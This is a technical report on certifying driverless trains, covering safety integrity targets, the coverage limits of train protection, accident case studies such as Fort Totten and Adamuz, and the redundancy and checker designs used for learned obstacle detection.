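| Stop exactly at the intended location | Some doors open beyond the platform | Above 1E-4 | Basic Integrity |
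| Compute operational speed and acceleration | The module plans to run too fast | 1E-6 | SIL 1 |
| Regulate traction and braking effort | The train moves during boarding, or pulls too hard | 1E-7 | SIL 2 |
| Monitor doors and platform gap | The train leaves with someone caught in a door or the gap | 1E-7 | SIL 2 |
| Start door opening | Doors open where there is no platform, or while the train is moving | 1E-9 | SIL 4 |
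| Monitor system status | The train runs with a failed safety-critical system | 1E-9 | SIL 4 |
| Emulate action from driver | The train moves wrongly, or fails to react safely | 1E-9 | SIL 4 |

"Determine maximum authorised speed" has no requirement because ETCS, if its input data are correct, enforces its own limits whatever speed the driving module selects.

The results aren't entirely consistent. The function "Compute operational speed and acceleration" has a similar hazard and the same ATP barrier, yet it still has to meet 1E-6. Different companies analysed different functions, which may explain the discrepancy.

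"Regulate traction and braking effort" can also cause overspeed, which ATP handles. But a train that creeps forward while someone is stepping off is far below its speed limit and inside its authority, so those limits don't stop it. The train's own control system blocks traction while a door is open and applies a holding brake at standstill. ETCS also brakes a train that rolls away, but only after it has moved a set distance, which can be enough to injure a passenger. The final rate of 1E-7 equals the starting rate for an accident that could kill someone but would affect very few people.

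Excessive traction can also pull a train apart. ATP can cut the power, but it doesn't measure the forces between the wagons, so it can't detect when a cut is needed. When the safety team raised this, the designers replied that the automation would receive data about the freight and could adjust its driving. Accurate data can improve a policy's decisions, but it doesn't limit them. The safety team pointed out that this adjustment is not a barrier, because it doesn't help if the automation itself fails.

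The train's control system releases the doors only below about 3 km/h, which guards against opening at speed, but it doesn't check for a platform. A train standing on a viaduct meets every condition that ATP enforces, so passengers could step out into the air if the driving module requested door opening. A train that stops in the wrong place is far less dangerous if its doors stay shut, which is probably why the stopping function is allowed to fail much more often than the door function.

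"Monitor system status" has to detect failures in equipment such as the brakes. ATP depends on the brakes, so it is a weak barrier against their failure. "Emulate action from driver" replaces the driver's actions, including safe reactions to incidents that ATP doesn't measure. The outside support listed for it is a French code of practice on passenger doors.

Both functions keep the full 1E-9, as do four others of the 39. For those six, the outside barriers earned no reduction at all.

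### Coverage

These results follow the general rule that a channel can bound a hazard only if the hazard can be expressed in quantities the channel measures or stores. The channel's coverage is the set of hazards that can be expressed this way.

Let m(s) be everything the channel reports in situation s. Suppose s₁ is safe and s₂ is dangerous, but m(s₁) = m(s₂). A guard that uses only m must treat the two alike. It can either let the train proceed in both, which fails to prevent the accident in s₂, or stop it in both, which causes a needless stop every time s₁ occurs. Neither proving the guard's logic correct nor making its hardware more reliable helps.

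Train protection does not detect a person caught in the gap between train and platform. The doors are closed, the route is locked and the signal is clear, just as they would be if the gap were empty.

Designers can extend coverage by adding reference data or a new sensor. Reference data is enough when the channel already measures the right quantity. ETCS estimates the train's position, so if it also held the position of each platform, it could keep the doors from opening anywhere else, as Foreste and Viacava propose. Detecting the person in the gap requires a new sensor, and if a trained model has to interpret that sensor's output, the new information no longer comes from a non-learned channel.

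Barriers other than ATP can also provide much of the protection. The analysis lists 15 barriers for the function that monitors the fire alarm, such as fire-resistant materials, emergency exit points and rescue plans. The function's final rate is only 1E-5, although fire can kill many people. However, six of the 15 barriers are proposals, and several of those would make up for having no staff on board.

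### The unresolved level of the driving module

Of the driving module's 14 functions, only seven fit the specification's assumption that Basic Integrity is enough. The other seven need at least SIL 1, and door opening needs SIL 4.

Raising the module's level would be expensive and would break its compatibility with GoA2 trains, so Foreste and Viacava suggest one or more of the following:

- document any existing barriers that the analysis has missed;
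- add independent barriers, for example in the train's own control system;
- have the processing module, which is already safety-relevant, supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs.

The first would be cheapest, but it works only if such barriers exist. The second fits the approach described in earlier sections, since a door interlock supplied with platform positions could be simple and contain no trained model. The third needs more care if either module is learned. The processing module bases some of its reactions on perception, so a guard built into it could be affected by perception errors unless engineers gave it a separate source of facts.

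An earlier European project, X2Rail-4, identified safety problems with the driving module. Its analysts did little more than give the designers their list of hazards, and some of the problems remained in the next version of the specification. Foreste and Viacava ask for a dedicated task force this time.

### What Positive Train Control leaves out

Positive Train Control (PTC) has similar limits. US law requires it to prevent four kinds of accident, which don't include collisions with trespassers or with vehicles at level crossings, although these collisions cause the great majority of deaths on US railways.

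Positive train control (PTC) doesn't cover a car stuck on a level crossing. The car's rubber tyres don't connect the two rails electrically, so a track circuit doesn't detect it, and no dispatcher has recorded it as a train. The approaching train has a valid authority and is obeying the speed limit, so PTC doesn't brake.

The four categories also leave out derailments caused by damaged track or failed train equipment. Track circuits detect some broken rails, and a railway can add other detectors, such as those for overheated axle bearings, each of which covers one more physical quantity.

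### Carmont, 2020

On 12 August 2020, a passenger train derailed at Carmont in Scotland after hitting debris on the track. Three people died, and the other six on board were injured. According to Rail Technology Magazine's *Rail Accident Investigation Branch releases Carmont derailment report*, British investigators found that 51.5 mm of rain had fallen between 6 and 9 that morning. A low earth bank changed the flow of the water beside the railway, and the water washed debris out of a drainage trench whose builders had not followed the original design.

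The line was signalled clear, and all the signalling's measurements were correct. No other train was in the way, and stones don't carry current from one rail to the other as an axle does. This was situation s₂ above, with the same signalling readings as on a dry morning.

A railway can slow its trains when a weather service reports extreme rain, and this limit would still be non-learned if the threshold were fixed. But rain is only loosely related to debris on a particular stretch of track, so the rule would slow many trains unnecessarily and could still miss a landslip.

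Better drainage reduces the hazard itself, but the work takes time. In May 2025, nearly five years after the accident, the British rail regulator reviewed ten of the investigators' recommendations. Stewart (2025), in *RAIB Report*, told the investigators that eight were still open.

### Adamuz, 2026

In January 2026, a high-speed train operated by Iryo derailed at Adamuz in southern Spain, and an Alvia train coming the other way collided with it. *Crisis del sistema ferroviario* (López-Carrasco, 2026) gives the death toll as 46. The Spanish rail accident commission (CIAF) reconstructed the last seconds from the trains' recorders and the interlocking's log. The table is based on the note that CIAF (2026) issued on 10 March.

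| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19:43:20 | The Iryo train enters the track section that contains the broken rail |
| 19:43:29 | Its main circuit breaker opens at 205 km/h, the first recorded sign of trouble |
| 19:43:33 | The Alvia enters a section in the station on the neighbouring track, with a clear signal ahead |
| 19:43:37 | A set of points loses detection, probably because derailed coaches have hit it |
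| 19:43:38 | The Alvia's signal turns red, and train protection applies its emergency brake at 216 km/h |
| 19:43:44 | The Alvia's recorder stops at 204 km/h, presumably at the moment of collision |

The interlocking and the train protection system, an older type called LZB, both worked as designed, but they could not directly detect a derailed train lying across the next track. They reacted only because the derailment happened to disturb a set of points, and by then only six seconds were left. The Alvia covered about 350 metres in that time. With the 3-second delay and 0.7 m/s² deceleration used earlier, it would have needed about 2,750 metres to stop.

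Braking at the first sign of trouble would not have been enough either. That sign came 15 seconds before the collision, and under the same assumptions the Alvia would have slowed only to about 185 km/h by then. The time to act was before the Iryo train reached the broken rail.

A track circuit should provide that warning, since a snapped rail interrupts its current, but it often doesn't. The broken ends may still touch, or the current may flow around the gap through the connections that return power from electric trains. *Investigadores del accidente de Adamuz concluyen que no hay un sistema* (Alba, 2026) reports that Adif, which manages the Spanish network, has acknowledged 44 clean rail breaks on high-speed lines since 2017, of which track circuits detected 18.

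These track circuits detected 41% of the broken rails, so coverage can be partial. If a safety analyst credited them as a barrier, 59% of breaks would get past it. The barrier would therefore cut the risk by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 1,000 in the example where the driving software's requirement fell from SIL 4 to SIL 1. The sample is small, but no plausible error in it would close that gap.

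El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una "rotura* (2026) reports findings by AITAT, which succeeded CIAF, that the rail at Adamuz may have been broken for about 22 hours. Other trains had passed in the meantime. In January, CIAF (2026) had found notches on the wheels of three earlier trains that matched the pattern on the derailed one. These findings are provisional until the final report. RTVE's *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa* (2026) describes an expert report that attributes the break to a combination of a badly made weld, sinking ground and dynamic forces.

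Adif had known about the gap in detection. Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara* (2026) reports a written warning from 2024. AITAT called for a way to detect breaks between one train and the next before its final report. *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that AITAT's experts believe detecting this break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment.

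## Obstacle detection by learned perception

Track circuits detect broken rails at least some of the time. But railway signalling usually doesn't detect a person, a car or a fallen tree on the line, so a driverless train on an ordinary railway has to detect these obstacles itself. The methods for detecting them rely heavily on trained models.

### How metros avoid the problem

Driverless metros mostly avoid the problem by keeping people and objects off the track. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) gives the example of the Paris line Météor, which has run without drivers since 1998. On lines of this type, barriers close off the track, and many stations have platform-edge doors that open only when a train is there.

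A fence makes obstacles so rare that the train can run without obstacle detection. It gives the train no information, so it isn't a channel in the sense used here.

Main lines can't easily copy this. A railway that fenced thousands of kilometres would still have level crossings, where cars must be able to drive onto the track, and trees could still fall over the fence. Platform doors have to line up with train doors, which is difficult where several types of train share a platform.

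Some open railways are easier to automate than others. The mining company Rio Tinto has run unmanned freight trains on a 1,500 km network since 2019, after ten years of work. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska see the remaining challenge as doing the same on crowded lines through towns and countryside.

### Learning confined to perception

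Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska propose a design for such lines that uses as little machine learning as possible. The interlocking and the radio block centre stay as they are. On the train, an extended version of ATP, which they call the kernel, makes every decision to intervene. Its rules are hand-written, so engineers can certify it under existing standards.

Learned models appear only in the modules that replace the driver's sight and hearing. Automatic train operation could use them too, since automatic train protection (ATP) limits its actions. The table follows the later version of the design by Peleska and colleagues.

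| Module | Dangerous error |
| --- | --- |
| Obstacle detection | Reports a clear track when something is on it |
| Signal classification | Overlooks a stop signal or a speed restriction |
| Refined positioning | Reports a good position estimate when it is wrong |
| Passenger transfer supervision | Reports that boarding has finished when someone is still at the door |
| Vehicle health supervision | Reports a healthy train when something has failed |

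The team set the last module aside. Drivers learn from experience to notice odd noises and vibrations, but nobody knows how much this contributes to safety, so nobody can specify how well a machine would have to do it.

The obstacle detector doesn't have to look for other trains, because the interlocking keeps them away. When the detector reports any other obstacle, the kernel follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far off, the train slows with its ordinary brakes, then speeds up again if the track clears or stops if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes to stop the train in time, the kernel applies the emergency brake.

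An obstacle report can therefore only slow the train. If the detector fails completely, the train still has its speed limit and movement authority, but nothing checks the track for obstacles. Signal classification is riskier in this respect, because a wrong "proceed" could loosen a limit.

Each perception module except vehicle health has two channels with separate cameras and computers. One channel might use a neural network and the other conventional image processing, or both might use networks with different structures and training data. A voter takes the more cautious result. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, and passes on the shorter distance if they disagree. If the channels contradict each other for long, the voter reports a fault. The kernel can then slow the train or hand it over to a remote driver or one sent on board.

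### From a 4% miss rate to one in a billion hours

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated whether such a detector could be good enough for a driverless freight train. Their target, at the boundary of SIL 3, is at most 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles an hour. They consider this strict enough because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

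The worked example assumes that an obstacle, or an image too poor to use, occurs twice a day. It also assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles; published results suggested that no single channel, learned or conventional, missed fewer than 2%. The detector combines three two-channel modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree. The detector fails dangerously only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

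| Configuration | Chance of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3E-3 |
| One module (two channels) | 0.04² = 1.6E-3 | 1.3E-4 |
| Two modules | 0.04⁴ = 2.6E-6 | 2.1E-7 |
| Three modules | 0.04⁶ = 4.1E-9 | 3.4E-10 |

Two modules fall just short of the target, while three beat it by a factor of about 300. The result would also satisfy the strictest European target of 1E-9.

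The drawback is that the train would stop needlessly about once a week if each of the six channels raised a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels, a majority vote among the three modules would be enough. By the same arithmetic, each channel could then miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles.

The team limits its claim to trains running at up to 120 km/h because it found no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection at higher speeds. It considers driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to certify for now, regardless of the rest of the design. Even at 120 km/h, a train needs about 900 metres to stop, given the delay and braking rate used in earlier sections, and freight trains often need more. The team's calculation covers only obstacles within the detector's range, and doesn't establish whether that range is long enough.

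The design is attractive because each channel seems to need little testing. If a channel detects all of 74 randomly chosen obstacles, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 4%. Testing the complete detector directly against the target would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. The design avoids this larger test by multiplying the channels' miss rates, which is valid only if their misses are independent.

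### Are the misses independent?

Gleirscher and colleagues give two reasons to expect the channels to fail independently. First, the channels have separate hardware, so a broken camera or power supply affects only one of them. Second, although fog, snow or a sandstorm can block every camera's view at once, the resulting images have no recognisable shapes, and the team expects at least one channel to detect this and stop the train. The channels could still fail together if they interpret images in a similar way.

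The team proposes a statistical test to rule this out. An algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its result, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets are related. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

But this test examines how the channels reach their results, whereas the calculation depends on how often they miss the same obstacle. At dusk, both channels may miss a car because its wheels and grille are too dark to see, and neither reports a fault because the image still contains shapes. The test could also reject a good pair of channels, since two detectors that work well will both tend to use pixels from the part of the image showing the car.

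Similar systems tend to fail on the same hard cases, and even a few such cases make it much more likely that every channel misses the same obstacle. Suppose 5% of obstacles are hard to see, and each channel misses 80% of those and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall, as in the worked example. But all six miss the same obstacle with probability 0.05 × 0.8⁶, or about 1 in 76, which means one missed obstacle every 38 days of running instead of one in over 300,000 years.

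This example is deliberately severe, but the detector would also fail to meet its target with a much milder overlap. At two obstacles a day, the target of 1E-7 an hour means that all six channels together can miss only one obstacle in about 830,000. If one in 100,000 were of a type that none of them could recognise, the failure rate would be about eight times the target.

Testers can measure the overlap directly by placing known obstacles on a track and counting how often every channel misses the same one. After 10,000 obstacles without a joint miss, they could be 95% confident that joint misses happen fewer than 3 times in 10,000. That would be useful evidence, but this upper limit would still be 250 times too high.

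In 2023 there was no public database of railway obstacle images, so Peleska and colleagues in Bremen tested their method of analysing networks on handwritten digits. The figure of 3.4E-10 is therefore best read as what the design would achieve if its main assumption held.

Both papers recommend adding sensors of different types, such as radar, lidar or infrared cameras. Using different sensors is a better basis for independence than retraining a network, because darkness that hides a person from an ordinary camera doesn't affect lidar. But all these sensors share some difficulties, such as detecting a small object far away, which a train moving at speed has to do.

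The railway standards don't credit this type of redundancy either. Under EN 50129, redundant channels count as protection only against random hardware faults, as Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge. They would instead have the detector assessed under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect training but sets no numerical target for them.

### Checking reports of signals

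Another approach, called Certified Control, uses a simple conventional program to check a learned model's proposals. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies this to railway signs. The trained model reports a sign and its place in the image, and the checker uses classical image processing to look there for features the sign should have, such as particular outlines. If it doesn't find them, it rejects the report.

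Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues then tested the checker in a simulated shunting yard, using a real trained detector and images from videos of the track (*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, 2024). They also added a shield with a map of the signals. The shield ignored any signal the detector reported where the map had none, and stopped the train if the detector found no signal where the map showed one. The table gives results for 500 simulated runs of each combination.

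| Checker | Shield with map | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 6.4 | 100% |
| Yes | No | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| No | Yes | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without either safeguard, the detector soon reported a stop signal that wasn't there, and the train stopped almost where it had started, which was safe but useless.

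The checker removed every false report, but it also rejected many correct ones. With the shield in use, adding the checker reduced correct detections from 9,155 to 2,094. This is why the two safeguards together did worse than the map alone. In some runs, the detector correctly detected a signal showing "proceed", which then changed to "stop". It detected the change too, but the checker rejected the report. The shield no longer helped because it had already registered a signal at that position, so the train ran past the stop signal.

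A checker that can reject a stop signal can remove a good reason to brake. With stop signals exempt from checking, 80.4% of runs with the shield were safe. Designers should therefore apply such a checker only to reports that would let the train keep moving.

None of these figures is close to what a railway could accept, and the team presents them as first results from a simple simulation. The map is still the more promising safeguard, because a conventional program can use it to flag when the detector has missed something.

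Checking against a map works for signals because their positions are known in advance, but no map shows where a tree will fall. A checker that only examines the detector's reports cannot catch an obstacle the detector misses.

### Proving that the track is free

One way round this is to require evidence that the track is clear, instead of evidence that something is on it. The French safety-software company CLEARSY built a prototype on this principle for the International Union of Railways. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes how it works:

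1. A neural network finds the track in an image from one camera and proposes a path along it.
2. A conventional program, the safety controller, looks for a rail on each side of that path in an image from another camera.
3. The controller checks that the two lines are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, the standard track gauge, and that the curves and slopes are ones a railway could have.
4. It calculates how far the verified path extends. If there is no valid path, the answer is zero.

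For safety, this distance must never exceed the length of track that is free. Suppose the network fails to detect a car on a level crossing and draws a path straight through it. The car hides the rails, so the controller can't find them there and rejects that part of the path. The train then stops for the car, even though no part of the system recognised it as a car.

In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), CLEARSY concludes that safety rests on the controller alone, so nobody has to justify the network's inner workings. This argument depends on the claim that only a free track can look like two parallel rails. The conclusion follows for obstacles that hide a rail, but the checks Henon describes concern the rails, and some obstacles leave both visible.

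A rock or a person lying between the rails may hide neither rail from the camera, and even a standing person can leave both in view. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide is standing midway between the rails. The camera's line of sight over the person's head reaches the ground about 2.3 times as far away as the person is. The rails at that distance look as far apart as two lines 62 cm apart would look where the person is standing, so the person fits between them.

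Trains are also much wider than the track. A vehicle 3 metres wide extends almost 80 cm beyond each rail, so it could hit someone standing beside the track even when the controller has correctly found that both rails are visible.

A controller could cover these cases by checking the whole space the train will pass through. The lidar version of Certified Control does something similar for cars, using points spread across the full width and height of the lane. But sleepers, ballast and plants are less regular than rails, so a camera-based check of the space between and beside the rails would probably be harder to write and verify.

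The cameras' range is also limited. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, rails 900 metres away are fewer than three pixels apart. Henon notes that the prototype's cameras had no zoom and measured distance poorly. The network was trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. The team calls the result a proof of concept, and Henon expects a real system to combine several types of sensor.

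The table summarises how each method deals with its main types of error.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six channels with a cautious vote | A miss by some of the channels | An obstacle that is hard for every channel |
| Checker for reported signs | A sign that isn't there | A sign the detector never reports |
| Map of signals | A missing report where a signal should be | Any obstacle, since none is on the map |
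| "Track free" controller | An unreported obstacle that hides a rail | An obstacle between or beside visible rails |

### What the rules say about machine learning

European railway software standards offer little help in certifying a learned detector. Haxthausen and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that the existing standards, including EN 50128, expressly forbade AI components above SIL 1, which would rule out an obstacle detector at SIL 3. They add that lifting the ban would not be enough, because the standards are used to check that software matches its specification, and a trained network's behaviour also depends on its training data.

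EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023, with a transition period. Slovakia's edition, for example, sets 30 October 2026 for withdrawing the older standard. The new standard lists AI and machine learning among its software architecture techniques, but makes no recommendation for or against them for Basic Integrity. The British standards body BSI has published plans for an amendment, which include examples of where AI could be useful in areas that are not safety-critical.

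A draft of that amendment appeared in April 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027. The draft adds explanations and guidance, including on generative AI, but no new technical requirements. Much of it concerns AI as a tool for developing software, rather than trained networks running on trains. The amendment is therefore unlikely to settle how a manufacturer could show that a learned obstacle detector meets SIL 3.

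EPSF, the French rail safety authority, set out its thinking in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), though it said it had no expertise in machine learning. French rules then contained no requirements on the subject. The authority distinguishes models that advise a human from models directly involved in a safety action, such as reading signals for a driverless train. When a model is directly involved, the usual targets apply to the whole system, not the model alone, so a conventional guard around a weak model can help meet them.

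EPSF also wants the part of the system containing the model to be certifiable and auditable, and its behaviour to be reproducible once in service. It warns that training data can go out of date. For example, a model trained to recognise one generation of signals could get worse as the railway replaced them, even if nobody changed the software.

European law may offer another route, since an applicant can use a less strict target than 1E-9 or 1E-7 by showing that the railway stays as safe as it already is. This matters for obstacle detection because human drivers don't meet the strict targets either. A driver at 160 km/h who sees someone on the track usually can't stop in time.

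A manufacturer could try to show that its detector is at least as good as a driver, which might take far less evidence than showing that it misses only one obstacle in 10 million hours. But it would need figures for how often drivers see obstacles, and from how far away, in the same conditions. It would also have to account for everything else drivers do after noticing something wrong, such as warning other trains.

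### What trials have shown

In the German research project AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners showed that driverless operation at GoA4 is technically possible on regular railway infrastructure, according to Claij's *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (2026). In the demonstration, a train prepared itself for service, according to heise online's *Projekt Automated Train demonstriert automatischen Zugverkehr* (2026).

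This is good evidence that the parts can work together outside a closed metro, but it can't establish how often the train would miss an obstacle. At the rate of two obstacles a day that Gleirscher and colleagues assume, a single train would need over 3,000 years to meet the 2.5 million obstacles required to test the 1E-7 target directly.

Learned obstacle detection could most plausibly start at low speed. Haxthausen and colleagues describe French trials of driving and perception systems at up to 25 km/h, with a human driver supervising. With the delay and braking rate used above, a train at that speed needs about 55 metres to stop, and the Dutch test train detected people at 50 to 70 metres. In a yard, a learned detector can therefore detect obstacles from roughly the distance required, and a needless stop causes little disruption. A collision at 25 km/h can still kill someone on the track,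 so the detector's miss rate still matters, but staff can measure it by placing test obstacles and repeating the same movements thousands of times.

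## Wrong, missing and forged data

Automatic train protection (ATP) can enforce a limit perfectly and still let a train crash if the limit is wrong. Foreste and Viacava concede this in a footnote to their analysis of driverless trains, where they treat ETCS as complete protection against overspeed provided its input data are correct.

They also set strict targets for the automation's own data. The on-board repository function that acquires the track description and the one that matches it to the train's route may each fail at most 1E-9 times an hour. Both are among the six functions for which outside barriers did not loosen the target. The functions that acquire the journey data and the train's own parameters have a looser target of 3.3E-6 an hour. The barrier listed for them is a proposed check in which ATP would compare the values with a second source.

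A failure rate per hour suits equipment that breaks down, but it is awkward for a mistyped speed limit, because the wrong figure is there from the first day and affects every train that uses it.

### Four properties of sound data

| Property | Meaning | How a railway can lose it | Typical check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | The value is correct and nothing has altered it | A table allows 160 km/h over points that trains may take at only 100 | Comparison with a survey or a second copy |
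| Freshness | The value still describes the present | A screen shows what a computer held before it restarted | Time stamp or expiry time |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | A train receives six of the seven speed restrictions on its route | A stated number of items |
| Authenticity | The value came from someone entitled to send it | A stranger with a transmitter broadcasts an emergency stop | A code calculated with a secret key |

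A message can pass a check on one property and still fail on another. An error-detecting code, a few extra digits calculated from the message, can reveal that radio noise has changed 30 to 80, but the code will still match if an engineer typed 80 in the first place. A genuine movement authority that is recorded and replayed an hour later is intact but out of date.

Missing data are most dangerous where a system treats the absence of a message as permission to proceed. A track circuit has to be energised to show "clear", so a dead circuit stops trains. But a train that fails to receive a temporary speed restriction runs at the normal line speed.

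### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the moving train's operator, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a track circuit that reported an occupied section as clear.

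These track circuits send a coded audio-frequency signal through the rails. In the equipment room at Fort Totten, a transmitter's amplifier was generating stray pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised while a train stood on the section.

The circuit had missed almost every train since 17 June, when a crew replaced one of the devices connecting it to the rails and raised the transmitter power. For five days, another fail-safe feature hid the problem. The control system sends speed commands only through sections that read as occupied, and a train that receives no command slows to a stop. Each undetected train stopped receiving commands, coasted through the faulty section and was detected again in the next one.

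Train 214 stopped with its whole length inside the faulty 225-metre section instead of coasting through, and the control system could no longer detect the train. Train 112, following behind, had received a command of 0 mph at 4:56:41 pm. Thirty-nine seconds later the command returned to 55 mph, and the train accelerated. The collision cut the power 48 seconds after that. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed.

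A learned driving policy on train 112 would have received the same command, and ATP would have had no reason to intervene.

Metro already had a test that would have exposed the fault. In June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station had failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Both times, the operator of the following train saw the danger and braked. By their own estimates, the first operator stopped about 50 feet short and the second about 20. Metro then told technicians to test circuits by bridging the rails in the middle of the section as well as at the end. When investigators did this at Fort Totten after the accident, the circuit failed to detect the bridge in the middle.

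Technicians doing routine maintenance on 17 June had bridged the rails only near one end, and the circuit passed. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew the enhanced procedure. (The leader of the crew that replaced the part said that she had tested three points and that all had passed. The recorded data could not confirm this.)

Metro also had software that searched past records for impossible movements. A four-car train cannot clear a section within three seconds of entering the next one, so a shorter interval means that the circuit stopped detecting the train. The engineers who wrote the tool recommended running it once a month, but a Metro superintendent found no record that anyone had done so. A monthly run could still have missed a fault that was five days old.

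The control centre's computer could have raised the alarm sooner. It flagged any circuit whose reports didn't fit the pattern of passing trains, but it did so about 8,000 times a week. Metro classed these alarms as minor, and the software deleted them after a minute if nobody responded. If all of a train's track indications had been gone for 30 seconds, the software also deleted the train without raising an alarm, because faulty circuits created more than 1,000 phantom trains a week.

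Treating every vanished train as an emergency would have caught the failure at Fort Totten, but it would also have stopped service constantly until someone repaired the bad circuits. The calculation of speed commands had no such check either. It used only the latest occupancy reports and did not account for a train having entered the section and never left, information that an axle counter is designed to keep.

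After the accident, Metro had operators drive all trains by hand, with ATP still enforcing speed. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line only in December 2024. Metro also wrote a test for stray pulses and had applied it to 1,482 circuits by the end of 2009. It found the Fort Totten type in 82 of them, including eight where the pulses were strong enough to need correction. The NTSB found the same fault in the old Rosslyn equipment, where archived data showed trains disappearing from detection as far back as 1988, the earliest year on record.

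The near-collisions at Rosslyn are relevant to driverless trains because people saw what the signalling had missed. The design by Haxthausen and colleagues, described earlier, leaves the detection of other trains to the interlocking. Rosslyn is a good reason to use the cameras to detect them as well, provided that a camera can shorten a movement authority but never extend one.

### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

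In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. On the morning of 20 October, four trains ran without receiving any of the restrictions. One approached a crossing near Barmouth at 80 km/h instead of 30, but nobody was hurt.

The Cambrian Coast line uses ETCS Level 2, so drivers see speed limits on a screen in the cab and there are no trackside signs for temporary limits. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the signalling data disappeared.

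Just after 23:00 the night before, the radio block centre restarted itself. Its software did this 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to conflicts it could not resolve. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory, though not the permanent ones, so a separate server had to send the temporary limits again.

That server was built only to SIL 2, although ETCS has to manage speed limits to SIL 4, so the designers added a human check. Before trains could run again, the signaller had to compare the restrictions on a screen with a printed list and then click a button.

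That night, one part of the server's software had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. This part sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and also updated the screen that showed what the centre was holding. The restrictions never arrived, and the screen went on showing the old ones as correctly applied. The button, which should have stayed inactive, worked as usual. A single failure had disabled both the upload and the human check, which had looked like two barriers.

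According to RAIB, either of two measures would have prevented the loss:

- a separate software path to carry the radio block centre's data back to the screen;
- a monitor to detect that this part of the software had stopped.

The server did monitor its communication links, but those kept working. Engineers had already used a third remedy, moving temporary restrictions into permanent memory, on the French high-speed line for which the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had developed a related version. Ansaldo STS thought this unnecessary in Wales because the signallers would check the screen.

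The written requirements did not include a separate data path for the screen. The developers probably didn't know the screen needed one, and the validation tests did not check for it.

Sending a count of the restrictions could also have helped. If the radio block centre had been unable to issue any authority until it received the message "seven restrictions in force" and all seven restrictions, the trains would have stayed stopped while its memory was empty. The count would have had to come from a source other than the failed server.

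A driver eventually caught the error. Drivers on the line also receive a weekly notice of restrictions. The first three drivers reported nothing, but the fourth reported a fault with the cab display after passing through the restriction. A driverless train would need a replacement for this check, such as a second list of restrictions sent to the train through a different channel.

At first, staff re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. They now deliberately restart a second time, then check the upload on a separate data logger. They also check every day that trains are receiving the restrictions. RAIB recommended replacing these procedures with a technical solution at SIL 4. The rail regulator's letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), lists that recommendation as closed, more than six years after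 the incident.

### Checking track data before use

Engineers can also introduce errors when they prepare the data for a line. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS Level 2 passed over points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. French accident investigators later recommended that assessments of ETCS data validation explicitly use testing and formal proof.

Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a system for doing this. Both work for CLEARSY, the company behind the "track free" prototype. B is a formal method for developing software, but they use only its mathematical language, mainly logic and set theory, to state rules that the data must obey. The process has four steps:

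1. A converter takes the track layout and the ETCS messages from a simulator's database and puts them into a structured file.
2. Each rule states something that must be true of every relevant item in the file.
3. A solver tests the rules and reports a counterexample for any that fail.
4. An engineer decides whether the data or the rule is at fault.

One rule concerns the spacing of balises. For any two balises i and j in the same group and on the same stretch of track, with positions x_i and x_j,

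|x_i − x_j| ≥ 5 metres

If a file puts two of them at 1,200 and 1,203 metres, the solver returns that pair. Another rule tests completeness by checking that the number of sections stated in a movement authority matches the number listed.

The team extracted 147 rules from four ETCS specifications, but the track file contains enough information to test only 43 of them.

| Subject of the rule | Rules | Testable from the track file? |
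| --- | --- | --- |
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, needs full decoding |
| Behaviour of the on-board computer | 30 | No, needs a simulated train |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, outside the track data |
| Bit-level encoding | 10 | No, tested separately |

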